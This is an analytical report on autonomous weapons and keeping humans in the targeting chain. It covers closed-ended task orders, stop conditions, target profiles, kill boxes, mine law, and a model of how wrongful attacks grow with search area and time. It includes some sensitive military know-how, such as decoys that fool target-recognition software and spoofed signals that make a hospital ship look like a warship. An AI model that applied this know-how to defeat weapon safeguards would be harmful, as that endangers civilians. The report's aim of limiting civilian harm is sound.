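# Keeping humans in the kill chain: limiting autonomous weapons to set tasks

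## What a weapon decides and what restricting its task means

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Navies have relied on simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Recent interest comes largely from drones, because an enemy who jams a drone's radio link cuts off the person who was supposed to approve each attack. One response, called task-restricted autonomy, is for a person to set before launch the target, the intended result, the place, the time and the conditions for stopping, and leave the remaining decisions to the machine. Whether this keeps people in charge depends on which decisions those are.

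This report uses "decide" loosely for machines, to mean only that software settles a question no person has settled, such as which of two trucks to hit.

### The kill chain

Militaries call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The American version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It goes back to a remark that General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's Chief of Staff, made in October 1996. He predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

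The chain can run quickly. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, gives the timings of one attack in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a neighborhood of the city at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course for it at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. (Hussein, if he had been there at all, survived.)

Suppose the target is an enemy air defense radar mounted on a truck. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes what happens to it at each step. In the find step, sensors detect something that might be the radar. Commanders have already decided where to look and which kinds of target matter most, and machines do much of the detecting. People and machines were already dividing the work this way in the late 1950s, when the computers of SAGE, the network that controlled American air defenses, turned radar returns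 into aircraft tracks and showed operators which defenses could reach each aircraft.

To fix the target, analysts point more sensors at it until they have confirmed that it is the radar and located it precisely enough to hit. Software can merge the sensor data and propose an identification. Tracking means watching the target continuously. If the truck drives under a bridge and the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or find it again.

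Most of the judgment occurs in the target step. Staff officers choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it. They estimate the harm to civilians and check the target against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (orders that set out when troops may use force). Then they obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps. In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack, and the weapon's operator must receive and understand that order. Software may then steer the weapon and time the detonation. In the assess step, sensors collect evidence of the damage and a person recommends whether to strike again.

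A machine can do some of the work at every step, so we may learn little about who chose the target from knowing that a person gave the order to fire. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot never sees the target, or even a picture of it. A computer reports a probable identity, mostly from radar, and the pilot weighs that against altitude, speed and other signals before launching. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further and treats the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That seems sensible for working out where decisions are made, though it stretches the word "weapon" well beyond its usual meaning.

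People already make many targeting decisions in advance. For targets known ahead of time, U.S. Air Force planners generally begin detailed work 72 hours before the day of the attack. For targets that turn up during the day, senior officers can delegate the authority to attack to an aircrew and set criteria that the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. Task-restricted autonomy does something similar with a machine in place of the crew. This is a large difference, because a crew can notice that the criteria no longer make sense.

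### What counts as autonomous

Lethal autonomous weapons still have no internationally agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The best-known definition, in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. The word "select" is a problem because, on a literal reading, it also applies to a homing missile, which finds its target with its own sensor after launch.

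Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon by what a person has decided. It engages targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged." They compare two weapons that both destroy radars. The American HARM missile stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew fires it at a particular radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for any radar that meets its criteria. The person launching a Harpy can therefore specify only the kind of radar and the general area, not the particular radar it will hit, even if its sensor is no more advanced than the HARM's.

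*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collects several other definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, much as the United States does. The British definition at the time required a system "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction," which excluded nearly everything in service when the British wrote it. A government that adopted this definition could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons even if its ships carried guns that the American definition covers.

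Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, considers the distinction between the homing missile and the Harpy superficial. People program the target parameters of both, so both are ultimately under human control, and the Harpy's parameters are only wider. This is correct but incomplete, because the width matters a great deal to anyone near the target. A commander who knows which radar a missile will hit can check whether that radar is beside a school, which is mostly impossible when the weapon is searching a whole district. It seems better to accept that the difference is one of degree and then consider how large it is. Horowitz has moved in that direction too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, he and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether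 it is autonomous.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually uses different terms for human control. A person is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for approval before each attack. A person is "on the loop" if the machine goes ahead by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after launch.

The same use of a weapon can have a person "in the loop" or "out of the loop", depending on which decisions the loop includes. Chapa, in a 2024 essay for the magazine Providence, uses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, as an example. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is out of the loop if it covers only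 the steering, but in the loop if it also includes the decision to attack that aircraft.

It is harder to say whether a person chose the target when a weapon attacks several vehicles at once. The American CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition can select its own target. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) explains that the Pentagon counts the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. No person is in the loop when the munitions select individual vehicles within that group.

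Politicians run into the same difficulty. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey quotes a British armed forces minister who held that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required." Carey calls this a contradiction. The two statements may be consistent if the first was about choosing the target and the second about the final approach, but we can't tell from the quotations alone. People also confuse the names of the weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) warns that "semi-autonomous," "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" are routinely used as if they meant the same thing.

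### Three dimensions of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz offer a way out of some of this confusion. They argue that people use the word "autonomy" for three separate things:

- the task that the machine performs;
- the relationship between the machine and the person, which is what the loop terms describe;
- the sophistication of the machine, from a tripwire up to software that learns.

A weapon's sophistication, its relationship to the human operator and the task it performs can vary independently. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) compares a toaster with a land mine. Both use very simple switches and run without a human once someone has set them, so they differ only in their task, which is toasting bread for one and exploding for the other. A self-driving car, by contrast, is sophisticated but has a narrow task. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a passenger still chooses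 the destination. Scharre told diplomats at the United Nations that year that the task was "undoubtedly the most important" of the three (CNAS, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2015).

Restricting a weapon's task leaves open how closely a human supervises it and how sophisticated its software is. If the task is to destroy one particular radar, an operator could watch the whole flight on video and keep a veto, or could lose contact a minute after launch. The weapon could steer by satellite to a fixed point or use a neural network to recognize the radar from the air. Conversely, a weapon with a very broad task could have an attentive supervisor and quite primitive software.

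So a commitment to restrict the task doesn't guarantee that anyone can call the weapon back or that its software works well. The dimensions are also less independent in practice than in theory. If the radar's crew drives it two miles down the road, a weapon that flies to a fixed point will hit an empty field, while a weapon that recognizes radars might find it or something else, so the person who writes the order has to know which kind of weapon will receive it.

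### Closed-ended and open-ended tasks

How much a task leaves the machine to decide depends on how the task is worded. "Strike this radar by noon, otherwise return" is a closed-ended task because it specifies the result (one named radar out of action) and when the task ends, whether or not the weapon has succeeded. The machine still decides things like which route to take, how to avoid defenses and whether it has found the right radar, but it may not choose a different radar or keep searching after noon.

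The order "Defeat enemy forces in this valley" doesn't specify who in the valley belongs to the enemy, whom to attack first, whether a truck carrying food is a target, what to do about soldiers who are trying to surrender, or when the enemy is defeated. Human commanders routinely receive orders like this, which state a purpose, and they work out the rest from training, conversation and common sense. If a machine receives the order, its software makes these decisions, and the person who gave the order may only find out afterwards how it made them.

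Many real tasks fall in between. Work calls weapons that hunt for a class of target inside a set area and for a set time "bounded search weapons". Their task is closed about where they search and when they stop, but open about which targets they hit. One of them, the American LOCAAS, could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of target signatures. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Its leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high even with a limited list of targets and a boundary around the search, especially if the search grew larger or longer.

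Proposals for restricting a weapon's task go by several names and differ in detail, but they all place the human decision in the instructions given to the system. Schraagen calls the approach "bounded autonomy," after Herbert Simon's idea that human reason works only within limits of knowledge and attention. In his account, people decide what the system should do and within which constraints ("mission autonomy"), and the machine then carries out an order that specifies tasks, conditions and constraints ("platform autonomy"). Carey, at the Lieber Institute, writes of "program selection," in which a commander chooses beforehand which classes of target a system may attack, under which rules and with how much autonomy.

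### What the law asks of the person who decides

Under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, those instructions must satisfy three basic rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules. These duties fall on people. Work stresses that the law does not let weapons make legal determinations, so a commander cannot leave the proportionality judgment to a missile.

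A closed-ended task makes these duties easier to carry out before launch. A commander can establish that the radar is military, look at what surrounds it and weigh the likely harm against the value of destroying it. For the valley, the commander would have to judge targets that nobody has yet seen. Even with a closed-ended task, the judgment can become outdated before the weapon strikes, because distinction and proportionality depend heavily on where civilians are, and a bus can park next to the radar at 11:30. Militaries already face a similar problem with cruise missiles, some of which fly for hours. Scharre and Horowitz note that the people who launch them may have no live view of the target just before impact. They rely on the type of target and a general estimate of the risk to civilians at that location.

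### Older weapons with restricted tasks

The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 meters after launch, then steered toward the sound of a ship's propellers. It was a "fire-and-forget" weapon, meaning that the crew couldn't control it once they had fired it. It had no software and didn't need programmed limits, because the crew fired it at a ship they had already found and it couldn't travel far enough to search for another. Many homing missiles since then have been limited in the same way by a short flight and a sensor with a narrow view. A drone that can circle for hours doesn't have that limit, so people have to impose one deliberately.

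The guns that defend warships are closer to what people now propose, because operators can adjust their limits. Engineers developed two of these guns, the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, in the 1970s without artificial intelligence. Once a sailor switches one on, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything that fits a profile, which includes minimum and maximum values that operators set for features such as speed and angle of approach. By 2015 at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that could fire by themselves under human supervision, including the larger Aegis system on American ships. Scharre and Horowitz attribute the acceptance of these systems to their narrow use, since they protect ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard or nearby, fire at objects and not at people, and have someone close enough to disable them by hand. Schraagen observes that the Phalanx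 and the Goalkeeper will also destroy a friendly target that fits the profile.

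## How a closed-ended task is specified

The crew of a warship can set a few limits on a Phalanx gun and then stay close enough to switch it off. A drone that flies out of contact needs a fuller order, because nobody can add to the order later. For the radar truck, it might read:

> Disable the radar truck in this morning's photograph, at the north end of the quarry. Use one drone and one small warhead. Call off the attack at noon, or earlier if the battery runs low or anyone comes within 50 meters of the truck. If the truck has gone, fly home.

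The specification for a drone sent to attack a radar truck covers the target, the effect wanted, the permitted means, the conditions for stopping and what to do if the drone doesn't find the truck. Some of these are harder to write than they look. For example, disabling the radar is a smaller effect than destroying it, so a smaller warhead may be enough. A commander who only needs the radar off while some aircraft pass could ask for less still, and if its crew switched it off in time, there would be no reason to hit it.

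Specifying when the task is complete is also hard. A drone that explodes on the truck can't inspect the damage, so its task ends with the explosion, even if the commander's end state, a radar out of action, has not been reached.

### Orders that software can check

Researchers at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School have tested robot submarines at sea since the mid-1990s. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes what they learned about writing orders for them. The first vehicle, Phoenix, ran software that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning. It worked, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such software correct for a given mission. For the next vehicle, Aries, they used simpler logic with a finite number of states, so they could check every possible outcome in advance.

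Their current format, which they developed with the missile manufacturer Raytheon, divides a mission into goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or an "exception," and the order specifies what the vehicle does next in each case. An exception occurs when the vehicle has broken one of its constraints or is about to. In the quarry, a person walking up to the truck would trigger one.

Brutzman and colleagues also list conditions that should end a task, because software that repeats a step without such a condition can run forever. The conditions include a deadline, a maximum number of attempts, low power, damage, danger to friendly forces, an overriding human command and a search that has stopped finding anything new.

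Software can then check the order for missing steps and contradictions, such as an instruction to search until one o'clock in a mission that ends at noon. Officers ask themselves whether they can honestly say "Yes, I understand and approve this human-robot mission." These checks show that an order is coherent, but they can't confirm that the truck in the photograph is a radar.

American policy already requires something like a stop condition. Under the 2023 directive, whose text CNAS (2023) annotates, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must either end the attack or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link to the operator can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

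### Controls on the weapon, the environment and the interaction

The order is only one place where people can limit an attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out a wider scheme, the result of a joint project between SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They distinguish:

- controls on the weapon, including the types of target it may attack, how far and how long it may operate, the effects of its munitions, and what makes it shut down or return;
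- controls on the environment, such as barriers, warnings and exclusion zones that keep civilians away;
- controls through human-machine interaction, which include supervision, the ability to intervene, and training.

They think users will need some combination of these in every foreseeable case, but that no single combination suits every case. The aim is for the user to have "reasonable certainty" about what the weapon will do in the place where it is used.

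In the radar example, the options for controlling the weapon can shrink quickly. A navy can warn civilian ships and aircraft away from its own fleet, but it can't keep civilians out of an enemy's quarry. It can only prefer a target in a quarry to one in a market square. If jamming then cuts the link, operators can no longer supervise the weapon, and nearly all the remaining control comes from the limits set on it.

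Boulanin and colleagues accept that weapons might sometimes operate without supervision, but only if the target is an object and the controls on the weapon and environment give the user enough certainty that civilians are safe. For weapons that attack people, they expect that some form of supervision or direct control will always be necessary, because a soldier can surrender or a civilian can join the fighting at any moment. They also warn that decisions made during design can't replace a judgment about the specific attack. Even if the manufacturer has limited the drone to radars, someone still has to consider the particular radar and the quarry it is in.

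### Aegis and its prepared modes

Commanders of American warships already make many decisions in advance. Aegis, their larger air defense system, covers everything "from detection to kill," and its main radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Operators control the software through "doctrine statements," rules that specify which automatic action to take when a target meets certain conditions. One rule might let the system fire by itself at fast, low objects heading for the ship, while another might require approval before it fires at anything that could be an airliner.

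In Carey's account for the Lieber Institute, the commander chooses among doctrines that allow different amounts of autonomy against different expected threats, and the system carries out the chosen one. The commander doesn't approve each intercept, but still makes a real decision and can make it without hurrying. The crew can also reverse that decision. As Work points out, Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters especially when friendly aircraft are in the area.

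Carey doubts that this arrangement would work by itself for attack drones. A warship is slow, mostly defends itself and has many people aboard for each machine. An attack drone might pass over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight. Settings cautious enough for the village would unnecessarily rule out most of the drone's autonomy over the empty ground, and changing them in flight requires the link that the enemy is jamming. Carey proposes loading a map before launch that sets different limits for different areas.

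### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for periods when they can't usefully intervene. Some machines act too fast for people to follow, and others, such as submarines on long patrols, do so little for so long that people stop paying attention.

The model for specifying a closed-ended task is the advance care directive, which doctors and patients began using in the 1970s. In it, a patient records which treatments to withhold, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, if they later can't decide. The directive is a precedent for making a decision that other people will carry out later and that could result in death.

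Devitt's military version would be the work of a team: the commander, lawyers, and specialists in simulation, decision science, technology and operations. They would run the machine through simulated missions, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones until people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a document with roughly these contents:

1. what the machine is and where it is vulnerable;
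2. the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs;
3. the types of mission it may carry out, and their limits;
4. the legal and other rules that apply;
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
6. who is responsible for what, including the manufacturer;
7. safety procedures;
8. how to manage and recover a damaged machine;
9. what the machine must record for later review.

This is broader than the order for the quarry because it authorizes types of mission. Someone would still have to write the order for a particular attack. Planners would also have to consider what happens if the machine does nothing. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help, even if that reveals its position.

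Devitt's most useful borrowing from medicine may be the standard for valid consent. A patient's directive carries less weight if they signed it after one hurried conversation or on misleading information. By analogy, a commander who received only selected facts about a weapon hasn't really authorized what it does. Because a signature is easy to obtain, militaries would need to check how the commander came to sign.

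But advance care directives have a poor record, as Devitt acknowledges. They have helped in some cases, including for dementia patients, but much research has failed to link them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. I don't find the second point reassuring. A doctor or relative can notice when a directive no longer fits a patient's condition, but the drone has only the stop conditions that someone thought to write. And unlike a patient, who accepts a risk to their own life, the commander accepts one mostly on behalf of other people.

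Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Armies often avoid such plans by giving subordinates only a purpose, but orders for machines have to spell out many more options.

### Omand's weights

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would leave more of the judgment to software. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded nobody could program autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions when fighting on land. He explains in *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas, adapted from remarks of June 3, 2026) that he has since changed his mind because of advances in AI.

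Omand lists the questions a person considers before an attack: whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, how many civilians might die, whether that is proportionate to the military gain, whether there is a less harmful way to do it, and whether there is time to wait. He regards these as trade-offs between competing values. Commanders would assign a weight to each value, and the AI would apply the weights. A log would record them so that investigators could hold the commander who set them accountable.

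Omand gives no formula, but a toy example shows how this might work. Suppose a commander values destroying the radar at 30 points and subtracts 20 for each expected civilian death. The software would attack if the score were positive, as it is with one expected death (30 − 20 = 10), and hold fire if it were negative, as it is with two (30 − 40 = −10). An investigator could later ask the commander to defend both values, which is an advantage over trying to reconstruct what a frightened person thought in three seconds.

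The log would be less helpful if the software predicted one death because it had failed to detect four people in a tent, since the arithmetic would still look correct. A record of the commander's weights also wouldn't prove that a trained AI system had applied them. Some lawyers doubt that the questions have numerical answers. Participants at a workshop described by SIPRI (2023) argued that certain rules of war require judgments about context that nobody can translate into technical indicators.

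Weights also differ from the limits in a closed-ended task. The order for the quarry ends the attack if anyone comes within 50 meters, whereas weights alone can allow it to go ahead if the target is valuable enough. A commander could combine the two by setting some limits that no weight can override, which seems much safer. Omand considers the problem easier at sea than in a crowded city, and he wants the weights to adapt to the context. But once the link is down, the commander can't adapt them, so either they stay fixed or the software adjusts them.

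### One mission in four grades

How many decisions pass to the machine depends heavily on a few words in the order. The table gives four versions of the radar mission, from narrowest to broadest. Each row adds to the decisions left to the machine in the rows above it.

| Order | What people settle before launch | What passes to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Disable the radar truck in this morning's photograph." | The individual target, its military status and what surrounded it this morning | Whether this is the same truck, and whether a stop condition applies |
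| "Disable any radar of this type in the quarry by noon." | The type of target, the site and the likely risk to civilians there | Which objects are radars, and which to hit if there are several |
| "Disable any radar of this type in the district by noon." | The type of target, the outer boundary and the deadline | Where in the district the attack happens, and so who is nearby |
| "Attack anything hostile in the district." | The outer boundary and a general purpose | Who or what is hostile, which targets matter and when to stop |

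Widening the order from the photographed truck to any radar in the quarry may add little risk to civilians. If staff have watched the quarry for a week and seen only soldiers, they can estimate the risk of a strike anywhere inside it. They can't do this for the whole district. An order covering the district is still closed-ended about time and type of target, but the judgment about civilians rests on an average over places that nobody has examined.

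The Harpy, which searches for radars to attack, works at about this grade. Borsari, writing for CEPA, calls its behavior predictable because a person selects the holding area and the range of radio frequencies beforehand, but adds that it could still cause collateral damage. The ICRC (2026) emphasizes that users of autonomous weapons can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. These positions are compatible because the Harpy follows a known rule, but the result depends on which radars are switched on and what is next to them.

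The difference matters for the legal duty to verify a target, which Sari (2026) divides into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and picking out the individual target. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object, so it lasts until someone or something has identified that person or object. People can do nearly all of this before launch for the photographed truck, but they can't finish it for the district because there is no individual target yet.

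Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, would vary the required control with the mission, where it happens and how the weapon works. They are more lenient about targets that planners already know and have mapped, since people have made the targeting decision in advance. Even then, they would have a person approve the attack, and they reject any weapon that selects and attacks targets after launch without further human involvement. This last condition clearly excludes the district example, but whether it excludes the photographed truck depends on whether finding the truck again counts as selecting it. The word "select" caused the same difficulty in the American definition.

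An order to attack "anything hostile" contains no usable description of a target, but the software still needs one. Moyes (2019) explains in *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* that any system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have a target profile, the set of conditions under which it applies force. If the commander doesn't supply the profile, it comes from the engineers who trained the software to recognize an enemy, perhaps years earlier, using examples that they chose and the commander may never have seen.

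### The target and the target profile

Even the narrowest order has a weakness, because the commander means a particular truck but the drone acts on sensor readings that match a profile. Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, calls these readings "proxy indicators" of the intended target. They include weight, heat shape, sound and radar signature. Whether something is a lawful target depends on who uses it and for what, not on these readings.

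An enemy can exploit this with decoys. Devitt imagines software that identifies cardboard cutouts of wheels as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, and an enemy who knows the model can make a decoy that fits it. Often the only loss is a wasted weapon, but the strike could also hurt people if the enemy puts the decoy near them.

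Brutzman and colleagues describe a worse case in one of their scenarios, where an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. An unmanned system that reacts immediately attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In another version, the system compares the signals with other information and needs a person's permission to use lethal force. It holds fire, raises the alarm and looks for the real enemy. The researchers wrote both outcomes themselves, so the scenario illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how often it would occur. The remedy also relies on a person, whom a jammed drone can't consult. The drone could hold fire by default, but an enemy could then protect a real warship by jamming.

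A weapon can also select the wrong target when nobody is trying to deceive it. If friendly troops capture the radar truck and drive it home, it keeps the same shape and heat signature. Soldiers who surrender may produce much the same heat reading as they did a minute earlier. Farmers and armies drive the same pickup trucks. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a profile made of technical characteristics isn't an adequate safeguard on its own, because the legal protection of people and objects can change quickly. They are particularly worried about vehicle types used by both civilians and fighters, unless people can reliably keep the civilian ones out of the area.

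A profile can also match a target that the commander could lawfully attack but wouldn't want to. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't shoot her. A weapon programmed to attack combatants might have shot her, perhaps legally. Probably no field of an order would have prevented this unless someone had foreseen a case like hers.

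Planners have partial remedies. They can program a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other places, provided their maps are current. They can narrow the profile, though a drone that accepts only a perfect match will miss a radar under a tarpaulin. They can also require several independent sources of identification. Devitt considers a drone that normally relies on its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its camera, it may no longer have sufficient grounds to attack and may have to withdraw. This rule is sensible, but it would cancel many of the missions for which militaries want autonomy.

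### Side effects

Suppose the drone finds the right truck and disables it before noon. It has met the stated end state, even if the explosion also set fire to a fuel store or cut off a village's water. An aircrew would usually understand that the commander didn't want that damage. The drone has only the constraints in its order, and the one about people within 50 meters doesn't cover fuel or water.

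Brutzman and colleagues want robots that do what people tell them and don't do what people forbid, but people neither order nor forbid most possible side effects. If planners forbade every action that the order doesn't list, the drone couldn't attack the radar's generator instead, but the permitted attack could still start a fire at the fuel store. The software that Brutzman and colleagues describe can detect when two constraints contradict each other, but not when a constraint is missing because nobody thought of it.

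Physical limits help because they don't require anyone to foresee each kind of harm. Boulanin and colleagues would expect a user to know the type and number of munitions that a weapon can deliver in an attack. One small warhead limits the damage from unpredicted mistakes, though it sometimes fails to disable the radar.

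## Limits on place, time and number of attacks

A boundary, a deadline and a cap on attacks limit the harm from unforeseen mistakes, as a small warhead does. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, quotes the 2023 report of a United Nations expert group, which said countries should limit the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of what autonomous weapons do. The American directive also requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. Neither passage gives a number, so commanders still have to work out how large an area and how long a search to accept.

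### Enforcing a limit without a link

Jamming a drone's radio doesn't affect its clock. An ordinary quartz watch gains or loses about half a second a day, so software can enforce a noon deadline almost exactly without outside help.

Enforcing a boundary is harder because the software needs an estimate of where the drone is. Drones commonly get this from GPS, which an enemy can also jam. The usual backup is inertial navigation, in which onboard sensors measure each acceleration and turn, and software adds them up to work out how far the drone has moved from its last known position. This needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam, but small errors add up too, and the estimate gradually drifts from the true position. In the Lieber Institute article, Carey argues that engineers can measure a system's drift beforehand and allow for it.

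A cap on attacks is easy to enforce for a drone with one warhead, which can only attack once. It is harder for a group of drones that can't communicate, because none of them has a record of what the others have hit. Planners who want at most four attacks from ten such drones would have to arm only four of them.

Planners also have to choose what happens when a drone reaches a limit. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, self-destructing and returning to a set area as options. The safest choice depends on where the drone is, since a drone that destroys itself over a village could hurt people there.

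### Kill boxes, no-fire areas and mines

American aircrews have worked within limits like these for decades. A kill box is a three-dimensional block of the battlefield in which they may attack ground targets without checking again with the commander who set it up. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) reports that each box was about 30 nautical miles long in the 1991 Gulf War. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, planners divided the boxes into nine squares, each 10 nautical miles on a side. While a box was "open," the army kept its artillery fire below an agreed altitude.

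Officers also used the boxes as a general map grid, so they might order a crew to refuel in one. New rules in 2005 ended this and reserved the term for places where aircraft were supposed to attack something. Kill boxes remain in use, and the American services issued a newer guide to them, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022).

An older edition of *JP 3-09*, the American manual on coordinating fire from land, sea and air, describes several related types of area. Any weapon may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination. A no-fire area prohibits both fire and its effects, so a shell that lands outside but throws fragments inside also breaks the rule. Troops may fire into a restrictive fire area if they meet the commander's conditions. Each area takes effect at a stated time. Restricting fire is easier than permitting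 it, because a unit of any size can set up a no-fire area, while a free-fire area usually requires a division commander or someone more senior.

These measures show that troops can follow limits drawn on a map, but they are weaker precedents for machines than they might seem. Commanders set up kill boxes mainly to speed up attacks and to stop friendly forces from hitting one another. An open box may still contain civilians, and the crew has to watch for them. Even a no-fire area has exceptions. Headquarters can approve a particular mission, and troops attacked from inside the area may fire back with the minimum force needed to defend themselves. A person can judge when that second exception applies, but relying on a drone to do so would be unwise.

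Mines are closer to autonomous weapons because they also attack without anyone's approval. A 1907 Hague convention (text published by the US State Department) prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss. Starting the clock when control ends would also be sensible for a drone that has lost its link. The convention has not strictly applied in any war since, although *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of its history, concludes that it influenced customary law on sea mines.

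The rules on landmines limit both place and time. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, armies must either put anti-personnel mines in marked and protected minefields or use mines that disarm themselves after a certain period. Mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missile must have one mechanism that destroys them and another that deactivates them. Requiring both is prudent because either could fail. Designers could give drones a similar backup, with a warhead that becomes inert soon after the deadline even if the navigation software has crashed.

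### How mistakes increase with area and time

A simple model shows why larger and longer searches worried the Pentagon's leaders when they considered LOCAAS. Suppose a drone is looking for radar trucks, and some civilian vehicles resemble them closely enough to match its target profile now and then. The expected number of wrongful attacks, meaning attacks on the wrong vehicle, is

E = (dA + rT)p

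where d is the number of look-alikes per square kilometer at the start, A is the area in square kilometers, r is the number of look-alikes that arrive each hour, T is the length of the search in hours, and p is the chance that the software misclassifies any one of them.

With illustrative values of d = 2, r = 3 and p = 0.01, a drone searching 4 square kilometers for half an hour would come across 8 look-alikes that were already there and an average of 1.5 new ones. E is 9.5 × 0.01 = 0.095, or roughly one wrongful attack in every ten missions. If the search lasts six hours, an average of 18 look-alikes arrive and E rises to 26 × 0.01 = 0.26, or about one in every four missions. The search is twelve times as long but E is less than three times as high, because the vehicles that were there at the start count only once.

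The squares that planners used in Iraq would be far too large for a drone like this. Each covered about 343 square kilometers, so at the same density it would contain 686 look-alikes. A thorough search would produce nearly seven wrongful attacks, even if no other vehicles entered.

In the model, the drone examines every look-alike exactly once, has the same chance of error each time, attacks after every error and never runs out of warheads. These assumptions partly exaggerate the risk, since a drone will miss some vehicles and others will leave before it reaches them. However, a drone that circles for hours may examine the same truck repeatedly. If it looks ten times, with an independent 1 percent chance of error each time, the chance of at least one mistake about that truck is almost 10 percent.

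Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the software mistakes one water tanker for a radar, it may well mistake the next. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it misclassifies all 26 vehicles in the six-hour search and a 99 percent chance that it gets them all right. E is still 0.26, but all the risk now comes from a rare mission with 26 wrongful attacks. A cap of one attack would limit that mission to one wrongful attack and reduce E to 0.01. If the errors were independent, the same cap would reduce E only slightly, to about 0.23, because two mistakes in one mission would be uncommon.

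A cap on the number of attacks is most useful against faults that nobody knows about. It doesn't limit how many people each attack kills. It also has to cover the whole operation, because a hundred drones with the same faulty software, each capped at one attack, could still carry out a hundred wrongful attacks.

Long searches are more acceptable where there is little to confuse with the target. The CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, sat on the seabed, detected submarines by their sound and launched a torpedo at them. Deveraux notes that it ignored surface ships, and there were hardly any civilian submarines, though it could still have hit a friendly one. On land, the United States suggested in 2018 that a commander could confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex and treat it much like artillery fire on the same ground. Most of the objects it misidentified there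 would still be military.

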